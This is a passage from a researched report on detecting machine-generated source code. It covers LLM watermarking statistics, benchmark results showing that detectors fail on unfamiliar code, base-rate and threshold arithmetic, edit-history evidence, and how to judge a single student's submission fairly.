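All of these methods look for accidental traces, whereas a watermark is a trace that the software running the model adds deliberately as it generates text. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known scheme. Before the model chooses each token, the software uses the previous token to seed a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list. The software then slightly raises the scores of the green tokens, so the model picks them more often. Readers don't notice this preference because the lists change after every token.

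Anyone who knows the rule for making the lists can rebuild them from the text and count the green tokens, without access to the model. The test is

*z* = (*G* − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ)).

*T* is the number of tokens scored, *G* is how many of them are green, and γ (gamma) is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. Text written without the watermark should contain about γ*T* green tokens by chance. The denominator is the standard deviation of the green count in such text, so *z* measures how many standard deviations *G* is from γ*T*.

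Suppose γ is 0.5 and 70% of the tokens are green. With 100 tokens, *z* = (70 − 50) / √25 = 4. About 3 in 100,000 texts without a watermark would exceed that value by chance. With 25 tokens, still 70% green, *z* = (17.5 − 12.5) / √6.25 = 2, and about 1 in 44 texts without a watermark would exceed that.

Watermarking has an important advantage over the other methods because its false-positive rate can be calculated. The rate does not have to be estimated from a sample of human code that may be out of date or unlike the code in question. The calculation assumes that the tokens are independent. If an unmarked text repeats a pair of tokens twenty times and that pair happens to be green, the text can appear to have a watermark. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each repeated sequence only once, which is especially sensible for code.

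"A Watermark for Large Language Models" gives a `for` loop as an example of text that is hard to mark. An early version of the scheme banned red tokens outright, which in code would often forbid a bracket or colon that the grammar requires. The later version only adds a constant, δ (delta), to the green tokens' scores. With δ = 2, a choice among ten equally likely names, half of them green, comes out green 88% of the time. A colon on the red list that had a probability of 99% still has at least 93%. The code keeps working, but the tokens the grammar requires carry almost no mark.

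By the count in the previous section, `load_scores` has 11 free tokens out of 60. If all 11 are green and half of the other 49 are green by luck, *G* is 35.5 and *z* is only 1.4. Reaching a *z* of 4 would take about eight such functions.

*Who Wrote this Code?* (2023) proposes a remedy called SWEET, which marks and scores only tokens with high entropy. In the example, *T* and *G* would both be 11, *z* would be 3.3, and two such functions would be enough. But the detector has to run a language model to work out which tokens to count, so checking takes more computation.

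Watermarks are much easier to detect in prose. In Kirchenbauer and colleagues' test with 200 tokens of news-like text per sample, 98.4% of the watermarked samples passed the threshold of 4, and low entropy explained most of the misses. The mark was also hard to remove. Even if someone who knew the lists changed 200 tokens in a fully marked text of 1,000, *z* would still be about 6.3. The mark is easier to remove from code, because many of a program's free tokens are names, and a code editor can rename a variable everywhere with one command. Xu and Sheng cite a 2024 study in which changes that preserved a program's behavior easily defeated code watermarks.

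Watermarking also requires whoever runs the model to cooperate. People who run an open model on their own machines control how it picks tokens and can leave the watermark out. A missing watermark is therefore no evidence that a person wrote the code.

Outsiders can sometimes check whether a model has a watermark. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026), an audit of a commercial model, describes a test that gives the model the same choice after different preceding words and looks for the shifts that red and green lists would cause. The model has to be uncertain about the choice, because a watermark has little effect on a near-certain one, which is also why code is hard to mark. Some of a model's ordinary preferences also look the same as a watermark.

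### The marking duty in the EU

Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires some providers to add machine-readable marks to the "synthetic audio, image, video or text content" their systems generate. The article does not mention source code. A program is text in the ordinary sense, so the duty can plausibly extend to code, but the wording does not settle the question.

The marking duty does not apply where a system only assists with standard editing or does not substantially change what the user put in. An autocomplete tool might be exempt, but a chatbot that writes a program from a one-line request probably would not be. Marks also have to be effective and robust only as far as is technically feasible given the limits of each type of content, and short programs leave little room for a watermark. A comment at the top of a file would be machine-readable too, but anyone can delete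 it.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the duty applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed more time for systems already on the market, so older products may have a later deadline. The duty applies to the companies that provide the systems.

### Choosing a method

The choice of detector depends mostly on what the checker already has. With plenty of labeled code from the same setting, a style classifier is a natural first choice because it takes little compute and matched a pretrained encoder in the largest direct comparison. Without labeled code for training, the task description is the most useful thing to have. Every method except a watermark still requires a small labeled sample to set the threshold.

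| Situation | Most suitable method | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Many labeled programs, and people will ask for reasons | Style classifier | Formatters and style guides remove some of the evidence |
| Many labeled programs, and only totals matter | Fine-tuned encoder | Gives no reasons and needs retraining as models change |
| No training data, but a known task and an open model to run | Entropy given the task | Many false alarms at the tested threshold |
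| No training data, and access only to a commercial chatbot | Rewriting | Slow, and weak on tasks with one obvious solution |
| A suspected model that is open | DetectCodeGPT, with that model doing the scoring | Much weaker if the code was generated at a high temperature |
| A provider that watermarks its output and shares the test | Watermark test | Needs long code and says nothing about other models |
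| A function of only a few lines | None | Too few free choices |

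## Why high test scores fail on new code

Most detectors do far worse under distribution shift, when the code they are tested on differs from their training data. Yotkova and colleagues found an extreme case in the SemEval contest. A classifier that used GraphCodeBERT's embeddings had a macro-F1 of 0.982 on the contest's validation samples, which are the same kind of code as the training samples. It scored only 0.251 on 1,000 test samples, which include other programming languages and kinds of software. Labelling each sample by coin toss would give at least 0.33, whatever the mix of human and machine code.

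### How a test can flatter a detector

Researchers often set aside a random part of their data for testing. Suppose a dataset has ten solutions to each problem, half by people and half by ChatGPT, and a random 80% of the programs go into training. Almost every test program will then have other solutions to the same problem in the training set. The chance that it has none is about 0.2⁹, or one in two million. A detector can therefore score well by recognizing ChatGPT's usual answer to each problem, as Hoq and colleagues suspected of their own classifiers. This doesn't help it classify solutions to an exercise that a teacher has just written.

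*CoDet-M4* was a step away from such narrow tests. Its dataset has about 500,000 programs in Python, Java and C++ from GitHub and from programming-practice sites, with machine code from five models, where several earlier datasets had used only ChatGPT. The best detector, a fine-tuned UniXcoder, had an F1 of 0.987 on a held-out tenth of the data, and 0.986 on Python alone. But the share of machine code in the Python test samples depends heavily on where they came from:

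| Source | Human | Machine | Machine share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeetCode and similar sites | 728 | 4,722 | 87% |
| CodeForces | 3,291 | 482 | 13% |
| GitHub | 5,500 | 2,491 | 31% |

A rule that calls everything in the first row machine-generated and everything else human would be right 78.5% of the time, without any evidence about authorship. A detector can often recognize the source, because LeetCode answers usually sit inside a class named `Solution`. UniXcoder must have learned more than this, since its macro-F1 was above 0.96 within each source. A simpler classifier made of decision trees correctly labeled 91% of the LeetCode samples in the three languages, but calling all of them machine-generated would have been right for 92%.

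Other clues get into a dataset by accident. About 5,000 of the 500,000 SemEval training samples have a stray first line like this one:

```text
python
n = int(input())
print(n * (n + 1) // 2)
```

Yotkova and colleagues think the models were imitating the way chatbots present code, in a block whose first line is the name of the language. A rule that looked only for this line scored 0.05 higher in macro-F1 than labeling everything human. Outside the contest, the rule would catch very little generated code, because the extra word makes Python stop with an error and most people would delete the word.

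Length can mislead a detector too. Ispas and Nisioi (2026), in *Archaeology at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, found that in the training data, which is nearly all Python, machine-generated samples averaged 1,053 characters and human ones 600. In the C++ and Java samples, the human code was longer. The ChatGPT Python functions from 2023, described in the section on what human and machine Python look like, were also shorter than their human counterparts. So a detector that labels code as machine-generated because it is long has mostly learned how one dataset was collected.

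### Training on one kind of code

Detectors built for ordinary prose, such as GPTZero, often fail on code. Khamitov (2026), in *Detecting Machine-Generated Code in Multiple Programming Languages and Domains*, credits this finding to Suh and colleagues (2024), among others. *CoDet-M4* offered detectors trained on code instead. In *Droid*, Orel and colleagues ran the CoDet-M4 detector on their own, more varied samples, and it scored 0.588 on Python.

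The scores in *Droid* are weighted F1, which gives larger classes more weight, so they are not directly comparable with macro-F1. The two-class test also assigned code that a model had completed or rewritten to one class or the other, which may explain part of the drop. But after Orel and colleagues trained the same detector on their own data, it reached 0.983 on Python. The detector could evidently do the task, but its original training data had been too narrow.

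Orel and colleagues also trained a detector on one kind of code at a time. The three kinds were general software, such as web servers and games; algorithmic code, meaning solutions to contest-style problems; and research and data science code. The detector was ModernBERT, an encoder trained on both prose and code.

| Training code | Tested on general | Tested on algorithmic | Tested on research |
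|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.993 | 0.537 | 0.765 |
| Algorithmic | 0.496 | 0.983 | 0.608 |
| Research | 0.470 | 0.480 | 0.726 |
| All three | 0.992 | 0.982 | 0.876 |

A detector trained on contest solutions is close to useless on general software, and one trained on general software does nearly as badly on contest solutions. This matters in practice because contest solutions are easy to collect and fill many public datasets. An employer who buys a detector that scored 0.98 on contest problems knows very little about how well it will work on a take-home project with several files.

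Research code is hard to classify, even for the detector trained on it. Such programs tend to be long sequences of steps with few functions, and some of those labeled human may have been written with a model's help. Orel and colleagues did not exclude human code from the years after coding assistants became popular. They later removed the 7% of human samples that a trained detector was least certain about, which improved the scores slightly.

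The training language also matters for Python. A detector trained on Python scored 0.989 on Python code, while detectors trained on a single other language scored between 0.690 (JavaScript) and 0.756 (Java). C++ and Java are similar enough that training on C and C++ gave 0.970 on Java. No other language in the collection resembles Python that closely, so a detector for Python should be trained on plenty of Python code.

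### AICD Bench

Orel and colleagues extended Droid into AICD Bench, which has about two million samples in nine programming languages, including code from 77 models. In its two-class task, detectors train on 500,000 algorithmic programs in Python, Java and C++. The million test programs include the same kind of code, as well as programs in five other languages, research code and general software.

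| Method | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a list of signs to look for | 0.623 |
| Gemma 3 27B with a one-line question | 0.585 |
| Random guessing | 0.457 |
| Fast-DetectGPT, without training | 0.450 |
| Calling everything human | 0.438 |
| Support vector machine on word counts | 0.431 |
| DeBERTa, the best fine-tuned encoder | 0.341 |
| ModernBERT | 0.306 |
| UniXcoder | 0.255 |
| Six classifiers that use syntax-tree features | 0.180 |

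Every trained detector scored below random guessing. The best was a support vector machine, which scored higher than all the fine-tuned encoders. It is a fairly simple classifier that looks for a boundary between two classes, in this case using the frequencies of words and short word sequences.

The score of 0.180 appears six times in the results, and a short calculation explains it. Suppose a share *m* of the test programs is machine-generated and a detector flags everything. Its precision is *m* and it finds all the machine code, so F1 is 2*m*/(1 + *m*) for the machine class and zero for the human class. The average is

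macro-F1 = *m* / (1 + *m*).

With *m* = 0.22, this is 0.180. The scores for random guessing and for calling everything human are also consistent with a share of 0.22. The six classifiers apparently flagged all or nearly all of the programs as machine-generated, so a school that used one of them on such code would accuse virtually all its students.

Orel and colleagues averaged the detectors' scores for four combinations of language and kind of code:

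| | Familiar language | New language |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar kind of code | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| New kind of code | 0.20 | 0.21 |

The upper left figure is an average over detectors whose scores vary widely, with a standard deviation of 0.30. Scores in the lower row vary less and are much lower. Python is one of the familiar languages, so the drop from 0.63 to 0.20 still affects a programmer who only wants to check Python. Detectors would also average about 0.20 if they flagged nearly everything and about 22% of the code in that part of the test was machine-generated.

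Comments may help explain why detectors fail on new code. People who solve contest problems seldom explain their code, so in the training data an explanation is a sign that a model wrote the program. But researchers write long comments in their own programs. Orel and colleagues examined which parts of a program most affected the detectors' answers and found that explanatory words such as "summary" often caused false alarms on unfamiliar kinds of code. The detectors also gave too much weight to standard pieces of contest programs, such as `class Solution`.

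The two chatbots at the top of the table had no training on AICD Bench, so they could not pick up its shortcuts. Orel and colleagues tested them on a 5% sample. Giving Gemini a list of signs and telling it to reason silently raised its score from 0.572 to 0.623, but a similar prompt lowered Gemma's from 0.585 to 0.549. These scores are better than GPT-4o's in *CoDet-M4*, where it was right only about 42% of the time on a two-way choice, but they are still a weak basis for accusing anyone.

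### Human code that every detector flagged

Orel and colleagues also found human-written programs that every detector in the two-class task had flagged as machine-generated, but no machine-generated program that every detector had missed. The human programs had none of the usual signs of generated code, such as wordy comments or repetitive patterns. Orel and colleagues conclude that models share a recognizable style, while human code varies so much that some of it is unlike anything in the detectors' training data.

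Part of this asymmetry may be automatic. If even one detector in the comparison flags every program as machine-generated, no machine-generated program can escape all of them. The six classifiers that scored 0.180 seem to have flagged everything. This would not explain why all the other detectors also flagged the same human programs, although detectors that flag most programs will often agree by chance.

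Separate work gives some support to the idea that human code has no single style. Kupfer, Hader and colleagues (2026), in *WWTC@UniA at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, found that human code clustered by programming language in the embeddings of a ModernBERT detector they had fine-tuned. A detector like this may learn the features of human Python and human Java in its training data without learning what human code has in common more generally. A program from a new setting then fits none of the clusters, but the detector must still assign it a label.

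Agreement between detectors does little to protect people from false accusations. Five detectors trained on the same contest solutions can all mislabel a physicist's own script as generated.

### The SemEval contest

The two-class task in the 2026 SemEval contest follows the same design, with training code of one kind in three languages and a more varied test set. The organizers' baseline, a fine-tuned CodeBERT, had a macro-F1 of 0.305. Many of the task's 81 entries scored well above that, but all the results below are far lower than the scores on familiar code.

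Ispas and Nisioi, who also used CodeBERT, came sixth with 0.737. They trained on equal numbers of samples per language, removed leftover formatting marks, and sometimes deleted comments or replaced text and numbers with placeholders so that the detector could not depend on them. To imitate the test, they trained on two languages at a time and checked the result on the third. They did not measure how much each step contributed, but the gap between 0.305 and 0.737 with the same encoder suggests that preparation matters at least as much as the choice of model.

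Berdichevsky, Nahum-Gefen and Ben-Zaken (2026), in *Dream at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, fine-tuned much larger language models to answer a question about authorship with a single token. Their official submission scored 0.730, and a version with a larger model reached 0.789. Three of their detectors had nearly the same score on the validation samples:

| Fine-tuned model | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|
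| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 0.991 | 0.450 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion parameters | 0.994 | 0.760 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters | 0.996 | 0.789 |

The models' validation scores differed by half a percentage point, so anyone choosing by that score might well have taken the smallest, which takes the least compute to run. Berdichevsky and colleagues also found that longer training improved results on familiar code but worsened them on new code. They trained only briefly and discarded most of the Python samples to keep the languages balanced.

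Yotkova and colleagues scored 0.674 with a final system that combines a small decision tree with rules for stray text. The tree uses two measurements, the share of comment lines and the share of verbs among the words in comments. Khamitov scored 0.638 by feeding only the comments to a model built for ordinary prose. Both results are a little surprising, since comments also cause false alarms in AICD Bench. The wording of comments may generalize to new kinds of code better than their presence does. But a student can delete every comment in seconds, which would leave Khamitov's method with no input.

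Subhiksha G, Sanjai M and colleagues (2026), in *Team Duo at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, fine-tuned CodeBERT as a detector. Its F1 was 0.994 on the training data but 0.353 on new languages and kinds of code. The lower figure is the F1 for the machine class alone, so it can't be ranked against the macro-F1 scores. The detector caught 88% of the machine-written code, but its precision was 22%, which means that humans wrote 78 of every 100 samples it flagged.

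Khamitov reports that 22.3% of the contest's 1,000 labeled test samples are machine-generated. If the rest of the test set has the same mix, flagging programs at random would also give a precision of 22%. The detector's figures then imply that it flagged about 89% of the human code and 88% of the machine code, so it was no better than chance at telling them apart.

The proportion of human-written code in a test set can also make a detector look better than it would in use. Chauhan and Nur report a test score of 0.845, which seems to beat every score above, but their per-class figures imply that about half of their test samples were human-written. Their detector caught 94% of the machine code and wrongly flagged 24% of the human code. With the contest sample's proportions, the same rates would give a precision of 53% and a macro-F1 of about 0.77.

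Chauhan and Nur put the Python share of the test set at about 28%, and a single score for all languages does not show how well an entry did on Python. Berdichevsky and colleagues give separate Python results for models that they had not fine-tuned, on the familiar validation samples. Given the same question and the same code, a Qwen3 model with 80 billion parameters caught 65% of the machine-generated Python and wrongly flagged 31% of the human Python, while the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 caught 3% and wrongly flagged 0.2%.

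### When the threshold is wrong

A detector can fail on new code in two ways. It may no longer rank machine code above human code, in which case there is little to do except retrain it. Or it may still rank them decently, but with all the scores shifted so that the old threshold flags too much code. Macro-F1 at a fixed threshold does not distinguish between these two failures.

The detector in *mcdok at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Skurla, Macko and Simko, 2026) was of the second kind. It scored 0.480 when it flagged every sample to which it gave a probability above 0.5. Raising the threshold to flag only samples with a probability of 1.0 increased the result to 0.698, enough for tenth place. Thenmozhi D., Adithya S and colleagues (2026) improved their result from 0.47 to 0.56 by recalibrating their detector's scores, also without further training.

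The different base rate accounts for some of this. In the training data, 52.3% of the samples are machine-generated, compared with 22.3% in the labeled test sample. If nothing else had changed, one could correct a detector's odds with

new odds = old odds × (0.223 / 0.777) / (0.523 / 0.477) = old odds × 0.26.

A score of 0.5 means odds of 1 to 1, which the correction lowers to 0.26 to 1, a probability of 21%. The threshold would have to rise from 0.5 to 0.79 to flag only code that is more likely than not to be machine-generated. Skurla and colleagues had to raise it to 1.0, so their detector must also have given unfamiliar human code scores that were far too high.

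Moving the threshold requires labeled code from the new setting, and it is easy to fit the threshold too closely to that code. Khamitov raised a syntax-tree classifier's score from 0.314 to 0.549 on the 1,000 labeled samples by moving its threshold, but the tuned classifier scored 0.467 on the official test set. Some of the gain probably came from fitting the threshold to those 1,000 samples in particular.

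### Hybrid code

AICD Bench also has a task that uses the four classes from the first section, including "adversarial" for disguised machine code. The training data for this task cover all nine languages, and the best detector, ModernBERT, had a macro-F1 of 0.617. The rows below show what it did with three of the classes:

| True class | Labeled human | Labeled machine | Labeled hybrid | Labeled adversarial |
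|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 76.7% | 7.4% | 14.6% | 1.3% |
| Machine | 2.8% | 78.1% | 13.2% | 5.9% |
| Hybrid | 2.2% | 58.1% | 39.1% | 0.6% |

It called 58% of the hybrid code fully machine-generated. Many of these errors involve programs from a collection that was absent from training, in which a Llama model had rewritten entire human programs. The model produced all of the text, but a person worked out what each program should do. Calling these programs machine-generated is a mistake under the benchmark's definition, but a teacher who forbids rewriting code with a model might not mind the error.

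The results in the same table are better if the task is only to detect whether a model took part. ModernBERT gave almost 98% of the hybrid code one of the three labels that involve a model, but it also gave one of those labels to 23% of the human code.

In the SemEval contest's version of this task, Skurla and colleagues came fifth of 32 with a score of 0.686. On samples from Droid, their detector did worst on hybrid code, which it mostly confused with machine code. The problem looks smaller when detectors are tested on familiar data. In *Droid*, adding a class for code that a model had completed or rewritten lowered ModernBERT's score on Python only from 0.989 to 0.940. Detectors trained on a single language other than Python scored between 0.504 and 0.633 on the same three-way choice.

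None of these scores distinguishes light from heavy assistance, so the hybrid label would be of little use in a course that allows autocompletion, even if it were always correct.

### Newer models and disguised code

Droid contains no code from reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, because collecting it would have cost too much. AICD Bench includes code from some reasoning models, among them DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5. But its models all date from 2025 or earlier, and none are from Anthropic, so its results are already out of date for machine-generated code.

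A detector can still work on code from a model it was not trained on. Orel and colleagues cite CodeMirage, a benchmark with ten models, on which fine-tuned detectors kept an F1 above 0.80 for models outside their training data. The detector that Daniotti and colleagues used on GitHub also worked on newer models' code, though less accurately. This evidence suggests that a new kind of program reduces a detector's accuracy more than a new model does. But both comparisons involve models that are now old, and a large change in how models write could make new models the bigger problem.

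Models also differ in how easy they are to detect. In AICD Bench's task of naming the model family behind a program, ModernBERT mistook 48% of StarCoder's programs for human work, compared with 0.6% of OpenAI's. The StarCoder family was trained largely on public human code. A detector's true-positive rate for one model may therefore be a poor guide to its rate for another. Even models from the same family can differ a lot. Averaged over all the detectors, the macro-F1 for naming the family was 0.149 for models that had appeared in training and 0.046 for other models from the same families.

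People can also disguise generated code on purpose, and detectors generally miss more of it unless their training data included similar examples.

### Testing a detector on one's own code

A published score is at best a reason to try a detector. The steps below give a much better idea of how well it will work in a particular course, company or project.

1. Collect human code from the same setting. Work written in a supervised room without a model is best. Work from before 2021 is safer than undated work, but it may miss newer Python habits.

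2. Generate machine code for the same tasks. Use the models and tools that people in that setting have now, with several different prompts, and give the models the same starter code and instructions.

3. Make hybrid samples separately, following the local rules. If students may use autocompletion, include human code with completed lines and decide beforehand whether a flag on it counts as an error.

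4. Remove accidental clues, such as stray language names, leftover chatbot text and differences in file format. Then see how well one can guess the origin from length alone. If that works nearly as well as the detector, the test samples need more work.

5. Keep all the solutions to one task together when dividing the samples, and do the same for all the work by one person. Hold back at least one whole task and one whole model that play no part in training the detector or setting its threshold.

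6. Choose the threshold on one part of the samples and measure the error rates on the other. Trying many thresholds on the final test and reporting the best one gives a flattering answer.

7. Test enough human code. If a detector wrongly flags none of *n* independent human samples, its false-positive rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/*n*. With 30 clean samples that is 10%, and with 300 it is 1%. Ten programs by one student count for much less than ten programs by ten students.

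8. Work out the precision at a realistic base rate, and again at a low one. For the detector in the first section's example, precision drops from 64% to 46% when the machine-generated share falls from a tenth to a twentieth.

9. Compare the result with trivial rules on the same samples, such as flagging everything, flagging nothing and tossing a coin. Several detectors in AICD Bench would have failed this check within minutes.

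10. Read the human programs that the detector flagged. If they mostly come from experienced programmers, from people who follow a style guide closely or from one type of task, the average false-positive rate understates the risk for those people.

11. Write down the date, the version of the detector and the models tested. Repeat the test when the assignments change, when people switch to a new model or when the vendor updates the detector.

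## Deciding about one person's code

Suppose a teacher has tested a detector on code from her own course and found that it flags 90% of machine-generated submissions and 5% of human-written ones. She runs it on an assignment for which the course forbids AI, and it flags one student's submission. Before she does anything that could affect the student's grade, she needs to know how likely the flag is to be right.

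### How often a flag is right

Write *M* for "the student used a model" and *F* for "the detector flagged the submission". There are two ways to calculate the share of the class to which both apply. One starts from everyone who used a model and the other from everyone with a flag, and they must agree:

P(*M*) × P(*F* | *M*) = P(*F*) × P(*M* | *F*).

Some flags fall on students who used a model and the rest on students who did not, so P(*F*) is the sum of those two parts. Dividing by it gives Bayes' rule:

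P(*M* | *F*) = P(*M*) × P(*F* | *M*) / [P(*M*) × P(*F* | *M*) + P(not *M*) × P(*F* | not *M*)].

This is the formula for precision from the first section, with P(*M*) as the base rate. For a class of 200 it gives:

| | 40 students used a model | 10 students used a model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 36 | 9 |
| False flags | 8 | 9.5 |
| Chance that a flag is right | 82% | 49% |

The detector works equally well in both classes, and the flagged program could be the same. The classes differ only in how many other students used a model.

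The rule is easier to use with odds. A flag multiplies the odds that a student used a model by the true-positive rate divided by the false-positive rate, here 0.90 / 0.05, or 18. The odds rise from 0.25 to 4.5 if 40 students in the class used a model, and from 0.053 to 0.95, slightly worse than even, if 10 did. The teacher seldom knows how many did, since estimates of forbidden AI use range from about a tenth of students to nearly half.

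A detector's percentage does not settle whether a person wrote their own code. Schnell (2026) points out in *Who Wrote This?* that "98% AI-generated" may be a rescaled model score, a percentile or the share of the text that looks generated. Even if the figure is a probability, it depends on the base rate that the detector's maker assumed.

HackerRank's *AI Plagiarism Detection*, a help page for a large coding-test platform, reports 85% precision for a tool that combines coding patterns with timing, pasting and tab switching. On average, about one flag in seven is wrong, and an employer whose applicants cheat less than usual can expect a larger share of wrong flags. If the 85% came from tests in which 30% of candidates cheated (an invented figure), precision would be about 60% at a company where 10% did.

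### Repeated checks

A course may set ten assignments. If the detector's errors are independent, an honest student has a 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, chance of getting through all ten without a flag. The other 40%, about 64 of 160 honest students, would be falsely flagged at least once.

Even very low error rates add up over many submissions. *Accused* (2023), a study of students' responses to allegations of using ChatGPT, gives the example of a detector whose maker claims a false-positive rate of 0.02%. At a university where 20,000 students each submit 20 assignments a year, that rate would produce 80 false flags a year.

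As the section on large code collections explained, errors on one person's work are seldom independent, because the person's style carries over from one assignment to the next. At the other extreme from independence, the detector would always flag the same 5% of honest students and never flag the rest:

| Honest students over ten assignments | Independent errors | Errors tied entirely to style |
|---|---|---|
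| Average false flags per student | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| At least one false flag | 40% | 5% |
| Three or more false flags | 1.2% | 5% |
| Ten false flags | about 1 in 10 trillion | 5% |

Real detectors presumably fall somewhere between the columns. A teacher who waits for three flags before acting would wrongly pursue about 2 of the 160 honest students if errors were independent, but 8 if errors depended only on each student's style. Those eight would each have ten flags, which anyone who multiplied the error rates together would take as overwhelming evidence of guilt.

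Judging one student's code is hard because the teacher does not know how that student writes. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (Garland, 2026) shows mathematically that this limits any detector that sees only one finished text. If the detector catches a useful share of AI output, it must also falsely accuse students at a rate that depends on how much their writing overlaps with AI output. Better engineering can't remove the overlap. The paper is about prose, but its argument does not depend on the kind of text.

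### Choosing the threshold

The teacher can reduce false flags by raising the threshold, at the price of missing more students who used a model. The table assumes that the scores of human and machine code follow two bell curves of equal width, placed so that one threshold gives the 90% and 5% above:

| False-positive rate | True-positive rate | Caught, of 40 | Honest students flagged, of 160 | Precision | Precision if only 10 used a model |
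|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 97% | 39 | 24 | 62% | 25% |
| 5% | 90% | 36 | 8 | 82% | 49% |
| 1% | 73% | 29 | 1 or 2 | 95% | 79% |
| 0.1% | 43% | 17 | usually none | 99% | 96% |

Actual detectors may miss more model-written code at strict settings. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best version of the detector in *From Tokens to Files* caught about 48% of the files that a model had written or altered. On 19,445 files from repositories created before 2022, its false-positive rate remained low, between 0.55% and 0.81%. Looser settings can wrongly flag much more human writing. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that the false-positive rate of the commercial detector GPTZero on essays rose about tenfold when less confident results were accepted and "mixed" texts were also counted as AI use.

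The 0.1% false-flag rate claimed in the strictest row is also hard to verify. By the rule of thumb in the previous section, a teacher would need to run the detector on about 3,000 human-written programs without a single false flag to support it.

No choice of threshold gets around the overlap between human and machine code. With equal numbers of both, Schnell gives the lowest average error that any detector could achieve as

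½ × Σ min(P_human(*x*), P_machine(*x*)),

where the sum runs over every possible text *x*. If people and models overlap by 60% on a short exercise, even a perfect detector would be wrong 30% of the time.

The right threshold depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose that acting against an honest person does harm *H*, that letting a real case go does harm *L*, and that *q* is the probability that the person used a model. Acting does less expected harm than not acting when *q* × *L* is greater than (1 − *q*) × *H*, which means when

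*q* > *H* / (*H* + *L*).

If a false accusation is 19 times as bad as a missed case, nobody should act unless the probability that a model generated the code is at least 95%. In the class with 10 users, only the last row of the table meets that standard.

A disciplinary case calls for something like this ratio. Racovan and colleagues argue that a missed case affects only the student's own learning, while a false accusation can do lasting damage to a student's record and wellbeing. This slightly understates the harm of a missed case, because honest classmates also lose when someone gets full marks for little work, but a false accusation is still more harmful.

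An employer screening hundreds of applicants for a few jobs has different incentives. A missed cheater may waste several interviews or be hired, while rejecting an honest applicant does the company little harm if the next one is about as good. A false flag mostly harms the applicant, who may never learn about it. *When Candidates Can Fake Skills*, an article from the human resources association SHRM, warns that false positives penalize honest applicants and recommends better test design instead. A loose threshold does little harm if a flag only adds a few questions to an interview the applicant would have had anyway, but a great deal if a flag means rejection. The company will not discover its mistakes in that case, because it never sees the rejected applicants work.

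### Edit histories and keystroke records

Writing a program leaves evidence that the finished file lacks. *Detecting Possible Cheating in Programming Courses Using Drastic Code Change* describes a student writing a program to find the largest of three numbers. The saved versions develop normally until the student gets stuck on the case where some of the numbers are equal. The next version is a different program, which the instructors found online.

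Davalos and Zhang (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?*, tested how well timing alone can reveal that someone pasted in a whole generated solution. They had 219 records of people doing short programming tasks, with or without AI help, saved every 15 to 45 seconds. No public records of such pasting existed, so they simulated 150. In the simulations, a single change typically supplied 82% of the inserted text, compared with 8% in the real records. Their classifier separated the two almost perfectly and misclassified only 1 of the 219 real records as wholesale pasting.

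Davalos and Zhang acknowledge that the separation is partly built in, because they defined the simulated behavior as one or two large early insertions. One error in 219 is also compatible with a true error rate above 2%. The classifier was much worse at telling people who used some AI help from people who used none, with F1 scores of 0.70 and 0.59. It is therefore of little use to a course that forbids all AI assistance, though it suits one that forbids only handing over the whole task.

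Retyping a model's answer by hand defeats a check for pasting. Students described this workaround more often than any other in *I never knew what Provena did* (Tran, Brown and Price, 2026), a survey about a recording tool used in an introductory Python course at North Carolina State University. The tool, Provena, stores each keystroke and edit, and lets an instructor replay how a file grew. Tran and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of one project in the course, in which most of the students with highly suspicious submissions had typed their code. These students still stood out because they spent little time actively working and wrote from top to bottom with few corrections. A student who plans on paper first might leave a similar record.

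A block of code can also appear suddenly for innocent reasons. Davalos and Zhang list drafting in another editor, dictation, offline work and instructor templates. HackerRank warns that its system will probably flag candidates who solve a standard question in their own editor and paste in the answer. Tran and colleagues describe another tool, whose plagiarism check flagged nearly every file because the assignments began with pasted starter code. *Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews* counts any edit that inserts more than two characters as a paste, which includes accepting an ordinary autocomplete suggestion.

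People can often resolve these cases when they see the full record. Among the 150 students with the highest scores at Purdue, Racovan and colleagues found four without enough evidence to go further. One innocent explanation was earlier experience, which would lead a student to use untaught features consistently throughout. Intermediate versions were often more informative than the final submission, and a score that fell sharply just before the deadline usually meant that the student was removing suspicious code. The reviewers had no way to confirm the other 146 cases, so four in 150 is not a false-positive rate.

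*Towards Comprehensive Metrics for Programming Cheat Detection* (2024) describes 30 cases among 300 students over three terms. Most of the cases were based on more than similarity to other code. All 30 students admitted cheating, and none later contested it. Each case took one to two hours, so this standard of evidence is practical for 30 students but hardly for the 267 whom staff identified at Purdue.

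### Earlier supervised work

A teacher who has a student's exam program can compare the student's homework with it instead of with human code in general. This addresses Garland's objection. If the student writes docstrings and careful input checks under supervision, the same habits at home are no reason for suspicion.

The comparison is more reliable for clearing a student than for showing that someone else or a model wrote the code, because exam code is short and hurried, often handwritten, and may be months old. A student who names a variable `x` under time pressure may well call it `total_score` at home. Style comparison makes mistakes even with far more material, as the authorship tests in the first section showed.

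Typing rhythm may be a steadier trait. *Test Security in Remote Testing Age* (2024) describes research at the testing organization ETS in which keystroke measurements from the same person were highly correlated across essays. A classifier can use these measurements to judge whether the same person typed two texts. It could catch a friend who takes the test in the student's place, but not a student who retypes a chatbot's answer, because the student is still the one typing. The same research found that copying and drafting produce different keystroke patterns, but the texts were essays, and writing code involves more pauses and jumps.

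Exam marks are even weaker evidence. The students identified at Purdue did worse on average in supervised exams, but half of them scored above 65.9%, and half of the other students scored below 75.7%. Many honest students also do well at home and badly in an exam.

### Asking the person to explain or change the code

The function `load_scores` from the section on what human and machine Python look like reads lines such as `Ada,91` and returns the scores by name. A teacher could ask the student who submitted it:

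- What happens if the same name appears twice? (The later score replaces the earlier one.)
- What happens if a line contains two commas? (Python stops with an error, because there are three values for two names.)
- Can you change it to skip blank lines?

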